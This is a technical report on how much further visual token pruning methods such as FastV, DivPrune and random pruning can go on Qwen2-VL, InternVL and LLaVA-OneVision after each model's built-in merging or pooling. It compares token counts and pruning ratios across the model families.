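# How much further visual token pruning Qwen2-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision allow after their built-in compression

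## Background: image tokens, pruning and the question of leftover redundancy

Vision-language models are language models that accept images as well as text. In the common open-source design, a vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and a small network, the connector, maps them into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the mapped vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. An image can yield hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, usually many more than the question has words, so they account for much of the computation needed to answer. Visual token pruning deletes some of them when the model runs, usually without retraining, with the aim of keeping the answer the same.

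Much of the early evidence on pruning comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model released in 2023, on which deleting tokens at random often worked as well as deleting them by a carefully designed score. Newer open families such as Qwen2-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision merge, reshape or pool image features before passing them to the language model. This built-in compression, meaning any reduction the model was trained with, may already have removed the redundancy that made it possible to prune LLaVA-1.5 with little loss in performance.

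### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which is built from the vision encoder of CLIP (OpenAI's network for matching images with captions), a connector and the language model Vicuna. The encoder receives every image as a square of 336×336 pixels, whatever its original size, and cuts it into patches of 14×14 pixels. This gives 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side, or 24² = 576 patches in total.

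The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers over 24 layers. In every layer, attention lets each patch vector take in information from the others. A finished vector therefore describes its own 14×14-pixel patch and some of its surroundings, so deleting it later doesn't remove only, or all of, the information about that patch.

Next comes the connector, which was a single linear layer in the original LLaVA of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA-1.5 uses two linear layers with a nonlinear function (GELU) between them, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) specifies. The connector processes each position separately, so it changes the length of the vectors but not their number. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it turns a 576×1,024 array into a 576×5,120 array, in the notation of *X-LLaVA* (2024); in the 7-billion version, the output vectors have 4,096 entries. LLaVA-1.5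 thus has no built-in compression, and 576 patches become 576 visual tokens whether the image shows a blank wall or a page of small print.

These 576 tokens come before the question, an arrangement that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as a prefix. The full order is system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), image, question, answer. The order matters for pruning because Vicuna is a causal model, in which a token can use information only from the tokens before it. The question tokens can therefore use information from the image, but not the other way round, so a method that chooses visual tokens based on the question has to get information about the question from the text.

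### Why the token count drives the cost of prefilling

A language model answers in two stages. In prefilling, it runs a forward pass over the image and text tokens before producing the first word of the answer. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reusing intermediate results that prefilling stored for every input token. Visual tokens take up memory in both stages, but the model does the full computation on them during prefilling. According to *OccamToken* (2026), they dominate that stage's computation and memory because they usually far outnumber the text tokens.

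Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the arithmetic operations in one layer as

4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm,

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of each token's vector and m the inner width of the layer's feed-forward network. The terms with a single n grow in proportion to the token count. The middle term grows with its square, since attention compares every token with every other. Papers on pruning like to stress the square, but at LLaVA-1.5's length it contributes little. The ratio of the middle term to the other two is n / (2d + m), and with Vicuna-7B's values (d = 4,096, m = 11,008) and 576 tokens this comes to 3%. Halving the visual tokens therefore roughly halves the operations spent on them. The quadratic part would catch up only at about 19,000 tokens.

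Pruning later saves less computation, and the same formula gives the difference. If n tokens pass through the first K of T layers and a smaller number n̂ through the rest, the total is K times the operations per layer for n tokens plus (T − K) times the operations per layer for n̂ tokens. In Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, removing half of the visual tokens before the first layer saves about 51% of the operations spent on the image, and removing them after the second layer saves about 48%.

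### How the methods choose

*DivPrune* (Alvar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) formally defines token pruning as choosing, from M visual tokens, a subset of a fixed smaller size that minimises L(P, P̃). Here P is the model's output distribution with all the tokens, P̃ is its output distribution with only the subset, and L measures the difference between them. No practical method solves this problem directly, because there are about 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 64 tokens out of 576, and testing each one means running the model. Practical methods instead choose tokens with a rule that is quick to compute, on the assumption that the chosen subset will also keep L low.

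Pruning methods also differ in where they delete tokens. A token removed before the language model never influences it, whereas one removed inside the model, say after layer 2, has already taken part in two rounds of attention, and later tokens, including the question's, may have absorbed information from it. Comparing random deletion before the language model with guided deletion after layer 2 therefore changes both the selection method and the location. Peng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, run random pruning in both places on InternVL3, so the two effects can be separated.

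FastV, by Chen and colleagues, prunes visual tokens inside the language model. It runs the first K layers (usually two) normally, ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive, and drops the lowest-ranked R% from all later layers. Chen and colleagues had noticed that in LLaVA-1.5's deeper layers, the system prompt receives most of the attention and the image tokens receive very little relative to their number.

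Chen and colleagues describe FastV's score as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, but *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the attention a token receives from the last text token. The last token comes after the whole question, so its attention can reflect the question, while an average over all tokens consists largely of attention between image tokens. Only the last-token description fits well with FastV's reputation as a text-guided method.

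*SparseVLM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) relies on the question more selectively. It picks out the text tokens with above-average similarity to the image, called raters, and scores each visual token by the attention it receives from them. It prunes at several layers, and at each one, the further the rank of the text-to-image attention matrix falls below the number of visual tokens, the more of those tokens it treats as redundant. The rank cannot exceed the number of text tokens, so a short question makes any image look redundant, and a scaling factor has to correct for this. SparseVLM then clusters the higher-scoring rejected tokens into a few compact ones instead of deleting them outright.

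DivPrune tries to keep the subset of tokens in which the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. It uses neither attention nor the question, and it prunes before the language model. It starts with the token whose nearest neighbour is farthest away, then repeatedly adds the token farthest from its nearest kept token until the budget is full. Alvar and colleagues call the solution exact, but the algorithm they print is greedy, and *VLM-Pruner* (2025) also describes it that way. A greedy search doesn't guarantee the best subset.

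*Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DART, which picks a few pivot tokens, no more than 2% of the total, by the size of their internal vectors or even at random. It keeps the pivots and the tokens least similar to them, and discards the near-duplicates. This takes much less computation than comparing all pairs, but it can keep two tokens that duplicate each other if neither resembles a pivot.

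*VLM-Pruner* notes that attention-based selection can keep many tokens with overlapping content, while selecting for dissimilarity can scatter the chosen tokens and miss fine detail. Cosine similarity can also make all visual tokens look alike if they share a large common component, which shrinks the angles between them. *Centering before Pruning* (2026) aims to correct this. The size of the common component presumably varies with the encoder and connector, so a ranking of methods on LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for other models.

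FastV and SparseVLM need attention scores, which fast attention routines such as FlashAttention do not write out. Zhang and colleagues offer a workaround, but Wen and colleagues still list SparseVLM among the methods that do not support FlashAttention. DivPrune and DART avoid this problem because they need only the token vectors.

Random pruning deletes a fixed share of the visual tokens, chosen uniformly. It does not score tokens or use the question, and on average it thins the whole image evenly. It is an important control because a guided method benefits from its guidance only if it outperforms random pruning.

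### Parity and headroom

In this report, the kept share is the fraction of visual tokens left after pruning. Score retention is the pruned model's benchmark score divided by the unpruned model's score. Parity means that random pruning scores as well as a named guided method at the same kept share. Headroom is the share of visual tokens that pruning can remove before score retention falls below a stated level, such as 95%.

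It is easy to run the two together, because on LLaVA-1.5 they tend to come up in the same breath. Four invented numbers show that they are independent. Suppose that two models each keep 25% of their visual tokens:

| Invented model | Score retention, random pruning | Score retention, guided pruning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 98% |

Model A has parity but no headroom, because removing three quarters of its tokens ruins performance no matter which tokens are chosen. Model B has headroom, but only with the guided method, which can remove three quarters of the tokens and stay well above 95%, while random deletion cannot. A reader who saw only the comparison between methods would think A was the better candidate for pruning.

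Model B also shows that a headroom figure means little without knowing which pruning method produced it. Parity between guided and random pruning can arise because the tokens are so alike that any sample works equally well, or because the guided method ranks tokens no better than chance. Testing only FastV does not distinguish these causes, but adding a method built on a different principle, such as DivPrune, helps. Score retention also rarely falls to zero. A model that drops from 80% on balanced yes/no questions to the 50% expected from guessing still retains 62.5% of its score.

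### The hypothesis

Qwen2-VL merges four neighbouring patches into one visual token during training. The central conjecture, from Wen and colleagues, is that each token therefore carries more information, so deleting the same number of tokens could lose more of it. Chen and colleagues had suggested something similar a year earlier about InstructBLIP, whose connector (a Q-Former) already condenses the image into fewer tokens. They offered this as an after-the-fact explanation of why FastV did slightly more damage to InstructBLIP than to LLaVA, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

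A small calculation shows why merging patches might leave less redundancy for pruning to remove. Suppose the four patches in a 2×2 block all show the same bit of sky, so that one token is enough to represent it, and random pruning keeps 25% of the tokens. If the model has not merged the patches, at least one of the four tokens survives with a probability of about 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If the model has merged them into a single token, the probability falls to 25% because the block no longer has duplicate tokens.

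The calculation assumes, however, that redundancy exists only within each block. A clear sky covers hundreds of patches, and merging them in fours still leaves many tokens that represent sky. The encoder's attention also spreads information well beyond any one block. And a model that merges patches may take in larger images, in which neighbouring merged tokens could be as similar as neighbouring patches in a small image. The architecture alone is not enough to determine which of these effects dominates.

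The hypothesis makes two predictions, which need separate tests because either could hold without the other. The headroom prediction is that a model with built-in compression will lose more of its score than LLaVA-1.5 at the same share of tokens kept, under both random and guided pruning. The parity prediction is that the gap between guided and random pruning will widen, because a bad choice now discards information that no neighbouring token can replace. If merging made every token about equally informative, deleting tokens would lower the score more, but choosing them carefully would still bring no advantage, as in model A. If merging left a few indispensable tokens among many uninformative ones, a good method could still prune heavily where random deletion failed, as in model B.

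## Count the tokens each family sends to the language model

Keeping 25% of the visual tokens can leave 36 tokens or more than 1,800, depending on the model and image size. Both predictions compare models that keep the same share of tokens, so testing either one requires knowing how many tokens there were before pruning. LLaVA-1.5 always sends 576 visual tokens to its language model. In Qwen2-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, the number varies by image, and each family uses a different rule to set it.

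### Qwen2-VL: one grid, merged in fours

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that encodes each image near its own size instead of resizing it to a fixed square, a method called native dynamic resolution. Older encoders stored one position vector for every place in a grid of fixed size, which ties them to that grid. Qwen2-VL replaces these vectors with rotary embeddings, which express a patch's row and column as angles and so work for a grid of any shape.

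The patches measure 14×14 pixels, as in LLaVA-1.5. After the encoder comes 2×2 merging, in which a small network (an MLP) turns each block of four neighbouring patch features into one visual token. For an image of H×W pixels, with d the length of a patch feature and D the length of the language model's vectors, the shapes are

(H/14) × (W/14) × d → (H/28) × (W/28) × 4d → (H/28) × (W/28) × D.

The first arrow concatenates the four features, and the second applies the learned projection. In the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, D is 1,536, according to the configurations in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). Each token covers 28×28 pixels, so an H×W image yields HW/784 tokens.

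Wang and colleagues give the example of a 224×224 image, which has 16×16 = 256 patches and enters the language model as 66 tokens. Merging reduces the patches to 64 tokens, and the other two tokens mark the start and end of the image. A pruning method should keep these two markers, although they carry no picture content.

Merging needs whole 2×2 blocks, so each side of the image must be a multiple of 28 pixels, and most images need a slight resize. The token count changes with image size in small steps. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts these with InternVL's much coarser steps.

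The language model in Qwen2-VL also receives each visual token's row and column as separate position numbers, while LLaVA-1.5's receives only the token's position in the sequence. A pruning routine has to preserve the original row and column of each token it keeps. Renumbering the remaining tokens changes their spatial layout, which may lower the score even if the removed tokens were redundant.

Qwen2-VL also compresses video over time by encoding frames in pairs, so two frames share one set of tokens. Wang and colleagues sample two frames per second and lower the frame resolution where necessary to keep a video within 16,384 tokens. The encoder treats a still image as two identical frames, which leaves its token count unchanged.

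### InternVL: tiles, then pixel shuffle

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced InternVL 1.5, which splits large images into tiles. Its encoder takes 448×448-pixel inputs, so preprocessing first resizes the image to fill a grid of tiles that size.

From the 35 possible grids of 1 to 12 tiles, the preprocessing picks the one whose ratio of width to height is closest to the image's. An 800×1300 image, for instance, is resized to 896×1344, which is 2×3 tiles of 448×448 each. If several grids tie, as 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 do for a square image, the preprocessing favors a grid whose area is at most twice the image's, to avoid enlarging small images too much. If there is more than one tile, it also adds a 448×448 thumbnail of the whole image.

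A tile has 32×32 = 1,024 patches, and pixel shuffle cuts this to 256 tokens. It moves each 2×2 block of features into the channel dimension, so that four positions become one position with a vector four times as long. With InternViT-300M, the smaller of the two InternVL encoders, the shapes are

32 × 32 × 1,024 → 16 × 16 × 4,096 → 16 × 16 × D.

The larger encoder, InternViT-6B, has features of 3,200 numbers, so the shape before the final step, again a two-layer MLP, is 16×16×12,800. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents InternVL 2.5, uses the name pixel unshuffle for the same operation, which again leaves 256 tokens per tile.

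The 800×1300 image therefore becomes six tiles and a thumbnail, which give 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. InternVL 1.5 was trained with at most 12 tiles, or 3,328 tokens including the thumbnail. In the InternVL 1.5 paper, Chen and colleagues raise the limit to 40 tiles for testing, which gives up to 10,496 tokens.

InternVL chooses its tile grid by aspect ratio first and size second, so even a small image can produce many tokens. A 200×600 image has almost the same area as a 336×336 one, but its 1:3 ratio requires at least three tiles. Three tiles plus the thumbnail make 1,024 tokens, compared with 256 for the square image. Qwen2-VL would send about 150 tokens for either image.

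InternVL's token count rises in jumps as image size increases. The area rule doesn't specify which grid to use when several pass, but since its purpose is to prevent excessive enlargement, the natural reading is to use the largest that passes. Under that reading, a square image 633 pixels wide gets one tile and 256 tokens, while one 634 pixels wide gets four tiles, a thumbnail and 1,280 tokens. Slightly resizing test images could therefore multiply the token count by five without the experimenter noticing, and a pruning ratio computed from the wrong starting count would be meaningless.

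Tiling also prevents patches in different tiles from exchanging information in the encoder, even if they are next to each other in the image. Only the thumbnail's tokens come from a view of the whole image, at low resolution. In the 800×1300 example, these are 256 of the 1,792 tokens, and random pruning removes them at the same rate as the rest.

When a prompt contains several images, InternVL 2.5 divides the tile limit among them and gives each image at least one tile. Each video frame gets one tile and no thumbnail, so 32 frames produce 8,192 tokens and 64 produce 16,384.

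### LLaVA-OneVision: full crops, pooled only above a limit

*LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the SigLIP encoder, which turns each 384×384-pixel crop into 27×27 = 729 features. A two-layer connector then maps these to the language model, as in LLaVA-1.5. There is no compression up to this point, so each crop enters as 729 visual tokens.

An image gets a grid of a×b crops, up to 6×6, chosen as the smallest suitable grid, plus a base image, which is a copy of the whole picture resized to a single crop. With T = 729 tokens per view, the total is

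L = (a × b + 1) × T.

If L exceeds a threshold τ, bilinear pooling shrinks the feature grids until each view has τ / (a × b + 1) tokens. Otherwise, each view keeps all 729 tokens. For a single image, τ is 10 × 729 = 7,290 tokens. Nine crops and the base image reach this limit exactly, so pooling starts with the tenth crop. With the maximum of 36 crops, each view drops from 729 to about 197 tokens.

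Any square image up to 1152×1152 pixels fits into nine crops. LLaVA-OneVision produces a great many tokens for such images and does not compress them. The conjecture that merging has already used up the redundancy therefore gives no reason to expect it to tolerate less pruning than LLaVA-1.5 on these images.

*When Less is Enough* (2025) reports compression of 1.7 to 2 for larger documents, probably measured per side of the grid. A scanned page of 1700×2200 pixels needs 5×6 crops, so its 31 views would produce 22,599 tokens. The threshold cuts that number by a factor of 3.1, or about 1.76 per side. The paper also compares a trained token selector with random selection on LLaVA-OneVision, but with the pooling switched off to avoid mixing two kinds of compression. The comparison therefore can't show how well random selection works on top of the pooling.

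When a prompt contains several images, each gets only a base view. This view has at most 729 tokens, because the preprocessing pads the image to a square and later removes the tokens that cover padding. Training examples contain up to 12 images, or at most 8,748 tokens. Video frames are always pooled from a 27×27 grid to 14×14, or 196 tokens per frame, so 32 frames yield 6,272 tokens. Li and colleagues chose these numbers to keep the maximum totals similar across the kinds of input, because they thought this would help skills learned on images carry over to video. They used pooling because raising the resolution had improved scores more than raising the number of tokens.

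One LLaVA-OneVision checkpoint therefore provides both cases needed to test the pruning hypothesis, with and without built-in compression. It does not compress the tokens of a moderately sized photograph, but it reduces each video frame from 729 tokens to 196, a factor of 3.7, which is close to the fourfold reduction in Qwen2-VL and InternVL.

### What merging keeps and interpolation averages away

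2×2 merging and pixel shuffle are equivalent because both concatenate the features of the four patches in a block. The connector therefore receives every number the encoder produced for that block, and information can be lost only in the projection that follows. Because the projection's weights are trained, it can learn to keep a detail such as a thin pen stroke that appears in only one of the four patches.

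Whether the projection has to lose information depends partly on the vector sizes. Four features from InternViT-300M contain 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers, which is also the vector length of Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-1.5 uses a whole Vicuna-7B vector for a single feature of 1,024 numbers, so a language model of that width could in principle receive all four features in one token. With InternViT-6B, the four features contain 12,800 numbers, and the projection has to reduce them if the language model's vectors are shorter. These dimensions make it plausible that a merged token carries more information, as Wen and colleagues conjecture, but they set only an upper limit. How much of the space the trained projection uses has to be measured.

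Bilinear interpolation instead computes each new feature as a weighted average of up to four old ones, with weights that depend only on position. Averaging discards the differences between the old features, so two blocks with different contents but the same weighted average become the same token.

The weights are also less even than in a plain average. *llava one arch*, a file of LLaVA-derived code on Hugging Face, rounds half of 27 up to 14 and calls PyTorch's standard bilinear function. The old grid is then 1.93 times as wide as the new one, so the sampling points shift relative to the old columns from one new column to the next. At the left edge, a new column draws on two old ones with weights of 54% and 46%, but next to the middle the weights are 96% and 4%. The exact middle column of the old grid contributes to only two new columns, with a weight of 4% in each. Around the centre of a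 video frame, this version of pooling comes close to deleting every second row and column.

If so, LLaVA-OneVision's video training already includes something like pruning on a regular grid. This does less harm than it otherwise would because attention in the encoder has already spread each feature's content to its neighbours, and because the model trained on pooled frames and could adapt to them. Adaptation matters for the other families too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL's encoder during the first two of three stages, so it could learn features that suit the merger. The model has no such chance to adapt when a pruning method deletes tokens at run time, which is a reason not to assume that fourfold pruning and a fourfold trained reduction are equally harmful.

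### Two images counted

The table shows the rules applied to two square images. The patch count is the number of features before any reduction, summed over all views. The token counts exclude markers.

| Model | Patches, 336×336 | Visual tokens, 336×336 | Patches, 1008×1008 | Visual tokens, 1008×1008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| Qwen2-VL | 576 | 144 | 5,184 | 1,296 |
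| InternVL 1.5 to 2.5 | 1,024 | 256 | 10,240 | 2,560 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1,458 | 1,458 | 7,290 | 7,290 |

Qwen2-VL splits the small image into a 24×24 grid of patches and the large one into a 72×72 grid. It then merges every four patches into one token, which leaves 144 tokens for the small image and 1,296 for the large one. The large image would produce fewer tokens if the evaluation limited images to less than about a million pixels.

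InternVL enlarges the small image to one 448×448 tile. A 2×2 grid would have more than twice the image's area, so the rule allows only one tile, and there is no thumbnail. The large image passes the area test with 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 grids. The table uses the 3×3 grid, which gives nine tiles and a thumbnail. In an evaluation that allows fewer than nine tiles, the image would get the 2×2 grid and 1,280 tokens.

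LLaVA-OneVision's formula gives two views for the small image (one crop and the base image) and ten for the large one. The actual token counts may be slightly higher, because *llava arch*, another file of LLaVA-derived code, appends one extra vector to each row of the assembled grid of crops to mark the line break. That would add 27 vectors for the small image and 81 for the large one.

For the small image, LLaVA-OneVision's crop and base image show the same square picture at the same size, so half of the 1,458 tokens repeat the other half, except for their place in the sequence. If random pruning keeps 50% of the tokens, at least one of the two copies remains at about 75% of the positions. If the model kept most of its score in this setting, that would be weak evidence of redundancy within a picture.

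Compression per patch therefore doesn't mean fewer tokens per image. InternVL reduces its patches fourfold and still sends 4.4 times as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5 for the large image. Qwen2-VL sends a quarter as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5 for the small image and 2.25 times as many for the large one. The two send the same number at 672×672 pixels, where Qwen2-VL has a 24×24 grid of merged tokens, and Qwen2-VL sends more above that size.

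An object that fills a tenth of the picture gets about 58 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, whatever the image size. In Qwen2-VL it gets about 14 in the 336×336 image and about 130 in the 1008×1008 image. Random pruning to 10% would leave one or two tokens on the object in the small image, so a loss of accuracy would not be surprising, but it would leave about 13 in the large one. For questions about the object as a whole, the hypothesis therefore implies that Qwen2-VL's headroom should grow with image size and could exceed LLaVA-1.5's on large images, despite the merging.

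Questions about fine detail may behave differently. LLaVA-1.5 receives the large image with eight of every nine pixels lost, so it can't read small print that Qwen2-VL can. Pruning therefore can't remove answers that depend on that print, because LLaVA-1.5 never had them. A model that receives more detail can lose more on documents and charts, and comparing the two models by score retention would count that against it.

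### Releases that share a family name

Results on the original Qwen-VL don't carry over to Qwen2-VL, despite the similar name, because the two models produce visual tokens differently. The 2023 Qwen-VL resized every image to 448×448 pixels and used a cross-attention adapter to produce a fixed number of visual tokens, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* recounts. In such an adapter, trained query vectors each use attention to gather information from the whole image. No token corresponds to a single patch or block, so deleting one doesn't remove one particular region of the image.

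InternVL's token count can also depend on the version. Pixel shuffle has been part of the design since InternVL 1.5 (full name InternVL-Chat-V1.5), but earlier InternVL-Chat models, some of which appear in pruning papers, may lack it. A 448×448 image would then enter the language model as 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and pruning 75% of them would only reduce the count to where later models start. The name LLaVA-1.5 can be ambiguous too, because Liu and colleagues also built LLaVA-1.5-HD, which takes 448×448 input and need not produce 576 tokens.

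Token counts changed little in later InternVL releases. *InternVL3.5* (2025) still splits images into tiles and reduces each tile from 1,024 features to 256 tokens, although it calls a whole tile a "patch" and the 1,024 features "visual tokens". InternVL3.5-Flash compresses some tiles further, to 64 tokens. Users can also turn tiling off, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) does for InternVL3.5-14B because its test images are small. Each image then has 256 tokens.

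Qwen2.5-VL keeps Qwen2-VL's dynamic resolution and merger. Its main change to the encoder is window attention, which saves computation on large images by having patches attend only to others in the same region. This doesn't change the token count, but features from distant parts of the image may share less content.

Qwen3-VL produces fewer tokens per image than Qwen2.5-VL because its encoder, SigLIP-2, uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a merged token covers 32×32. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens for an 896×896 image, compared with 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL. A pruning method that keeps 25% leaves 196 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 256 in Qwen2.5-VL. The two square images in the table don't divide evenly into blocks of 32 pixels, so the formula gives about 110 tokens for the smaller and 990 for the larger, before rounding.

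Qwen3-VL also changes where image information enters the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepStack, which takes features from several depths of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens' vectors at several layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), these added features use the same grid and number of tokens as the main input, so the sequence doesn't get longer. The original DeepStack used the later layers to bring in crops from a larger version of the image, so it added resolution, unlike Qwen3-VL's version.

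DeepStack adds more image features to the visual tokens as they pass through the language model's layers. Any ranking of tokens made before the last addition, whether before the language model or inside it, therefore uses incomplete vectors. When a pruning routine deletes a token, it must also delete the matching row from every later set of features, or those sets will no longer line up with the remaining tokens. A pruning program written for Qwen2-VL won't do this.

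Qwen3.5 differs even more from the models that FastV and similar methods were designed for. Its 2-billion-parameter version also uses 16-pixel patches, but *ReLoop-UME* lists only six of its 24 language-model layers as full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which does not compute a score for every pair of tokens. Attention-guided methods can therefore get their usual scores only at every fourth layer.

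LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also needs a separate token count, because the pooling threshold and the 729 tokens per crop apply to the 2024 model. A pruning result for one release is evidence about the other only if their encoders and token rules match.

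## Put pruning ratios and input resolutions on one scale

Pruning papers often report that a method removed 88.9% of the visual tokens. The figure comes from LLaVA-1.5, where it means keeping 64 of 576 tokens, or one in nine. Papers on newer models reuse the percentage, but there it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of patches or tokens.

### Three ways to count

Suppose that an image has P patches, that built-in compression turns every c patches into one visual token, so that V = P/c, and that a pruning method keeps k tokens. There are then two percentages that a paper could report:

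reduction counted from visual tokens = 1 − k/V

reduction counted from patches = 1 − k/P = 1 − (k/V)/c

LLaVA-1.5 has one patch per visual token (c = 1), so the percentage reduction is the same whether it is measured from patches or from tokens. Qwen2-VL merges four patches into each token (c = 4), so it has 75% fewer tokens than patches before any pruning starts. Pruning 88.9% of those tokens brings the total reduction from the original patch count to 97.2%.

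A third measure is the image area per kept token, which is the number of pixels in the original image divided by k. It doesn't depend on what a paper counts as 100%, so it can be compared across model families and image sizes. The table gives this area, expressed as a square, for the two square images counted earlier, with one ninth of their visual tokens kept.

| Model | Tokens kept, 336×336 | Area per kept token | Tokens kept, 1008×1008 | Area per kept token |
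|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64 | 42×42 | 64 | 126×126 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16 | 84×84 | 144 | 84×84 |
| InternVL 1.5 to 2.5 | 28 | 63×63 | 284 | 60×60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 162 | 26×26 | 810 | 35×35 |

All eight cases have a pruning ratio of 88.9%, but a kept token in Qwen2-VL represents four times as much area as one in LLaVA-1.5 on the small image and less than half as much on the large image.

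The area measure is also limited because it treats a blank wall and a page of small print alike. InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision also cover the picture twice, once in crops and once in a thumbnail, so their figures average over fine and coarse tokens. In the InternVL3 tests in *Disagree to Prune* (2026), the thumbnail's 256 tokens make up at least 15% of all visual tokens. A method that keeps 10% in those tests therefore leaves the language model with fewer tokens than the thumbnail alone would supply.

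Papers report the percentage of visual tokens kept either before or after merging. *Prune Redundancy, Preserve Essence* (2026) tests Qwen2-VL with 33.3%, 22.2% and 11.1% of the visual tokens kept, counted after merging. *PixelPrune* (2026) counts the patches that remain in Qwen3-VL before merging. The two percentages are the same if a method drops whole 2×2 blocks of patches, because merging then divides both the kept and the original patch counts by four. Dividing the tokens kept after merging by the original patches overstates the effect of pruning, because the result includes the fourfold reduction from merging.

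### One experiment on Qwen2-VL, counted twice

Wen and colleagues, who proposed that merged tokens carry more information, tested FastV on Qwen2-VL-7B with seven benchmarks, including GQA (questions about everyday scenes), POPE (yes/no questions about whether an object is present) and TextVQA (questions about text in photographs). They ran FastV at three reduction ratios, first counting from visual tokens and then taking the fourfold merging into account. The table gives the average share of the score retained.

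| Stated reduction | Counted from visual tokens | Merging included |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| 77.8% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| 88.9% | 84.0% | 99.6% |

The middle column shows substantial, uneven damage. At 88.9%, the model retains about 89% of its score on ScienceQA but only 73% on TextVQA. The right-hand column shows no damage. Wen and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that compression during training deserves more research.

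How surprising this is depends on how many tokens FastV removed in the right-hand column. The paper lists no token counts for these runs, so we have to work the number out from its formula, which multiplies the merging's compression ratio (4) by FastV's own reduction. The formula can be read in two ways, and both readings are inferences.

If the two terms are compression factors, an 88.9% reduction is a total factor of 9, which is 4 from merging times 2.25 from FastV. FastV then keeps 1/2.25 = 44.4% of the merged tokens. At a 77.8% reduction, the total factor is 4.5 and FastV keeps 88.9% of the merged tokens. At 66.7%, the total factor is 3, which is less than merging alone achieves, so FastV would have nothing left to remove.

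The paper, however, calls the result and FastV's term reduction *rates*. Taken literally, this means that 88.9% is 4 × 22.2%, and FastV removes only 22.2% of the merged tokens in the last row, 19.4% in the middle one and 16.7% in the first. This is a strange way to add up reductions, since removing 30% of the tokens would count as a reduction of 120%, but it fits the results better. In the 66.7% row, where nothing would be pruned under the first reading, the scores differ slightly from those of the unpruned model (61.9 instead of 62.2 on GQA, 2296 instead of 2317 on MME). The score would also fall oddly under the first reading. Removing 55.6% of the merged tokens would lower it by 0.4 points, removing the next 11 percent of the tokens by 5.6 points, and removing the 11 percent after that by 3. Small differences between runs could have other causes, so this doesn't settle the matter.

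On either reading, the right-hand column describes milder pruning of the same model. FastV keeps at least 44% of the merged tokens there, compared with as little as 11% in the middle column. The scores are near 100% mostly because the denominator changed. They still show that FastV can remove about a fifth, and perhaps half, of Qwen2-VL's merged tokens with almost no loss. Someone who already runs Qwen2-VL gains only from this further pruning, because merging is built into the model.

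Counting from patches does suit a different question, whether it is better to shorten the sequence by training or by pruning afterwards. Wen and colleagues compare Qwen2-VL in the right-hand column with LLaVA-1.5, which retains 78.2% under FastV with 64 tokens. If the first reading is correct, both models keep one token per nine patches at the 88.9% reduction, and the model trained to merge does far better. But Wen and colleagues do not give the pixel limits for Qwen2-VL, and if its images had more patches than LLaVA-1.5's, it also kept more tokens.

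If we count pruning ratios from the visual tokens in both models, Qwen2-VL loses less than LLaVA-1.5 despite its built-in compression, which the hypothesis did not predict. On the seven benchmarks shared by both experiments, with FastV pruning 88.9% of visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5 retains about 75% of its unpruned performance and Qwen2-VL retains 84%. The unknown image sizes could explain this difference, and so could a weakness of FastV specific to LLaVA-1.5. Peng and colleagues also measured much lower retention for FastV on Qwen2.5-VL in their benchmark. The experiment does not test parity with random pruning, because Wen and colleagues did not run random pruning on Qwen2-VL.

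### The odds for a small detail

A calculation shows how much the choice of count could matter to random pruning. It is an invented example with no experiment behind it. Suppose that a detail covers a block of 4×4 = 16 patches and that each token survives with a probability of one in nine. Without merging, the probability that at least one of the 16 tokens survives is

1 − (8/9)¹⁶ ≈ 85%.

After 2×2 merging, the same detail occupies four tokens, and the probability drops to

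1 − (8/9)⁴ ≈ 38%.

If the 88.9% had referred to patches, 44.4% of the merged tokens would remain, and the probability would be 1 − (5/9)⁴, or about 90%. Whether the detail usually survives therefore depends on whether the stated ratio refers to patches or merged tokens.

The 38% figure assumes that the detail lines up with the merging blocks. If the detail is shifted one patch horizontally and one vertically, it touches nine merged tokens, and the probability that at least one survives rises to 65%, although most of these tokens also encode part of the surroundings.

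With or without merging, random pruning keeps one ninth of the detail on average, or 1.8 patches' worth out of 16. Merging makes the result more variable. Some of the detail is likely to survive when it is spread over many small tokens, but four large tokens are usually all dropped, and occasionally a quarter of the detail or more remains. A guided method that recognises the detail can avoid this risk, so in this sketch merging should widen the gap between guided and random pruning, in line with the parity prediction.

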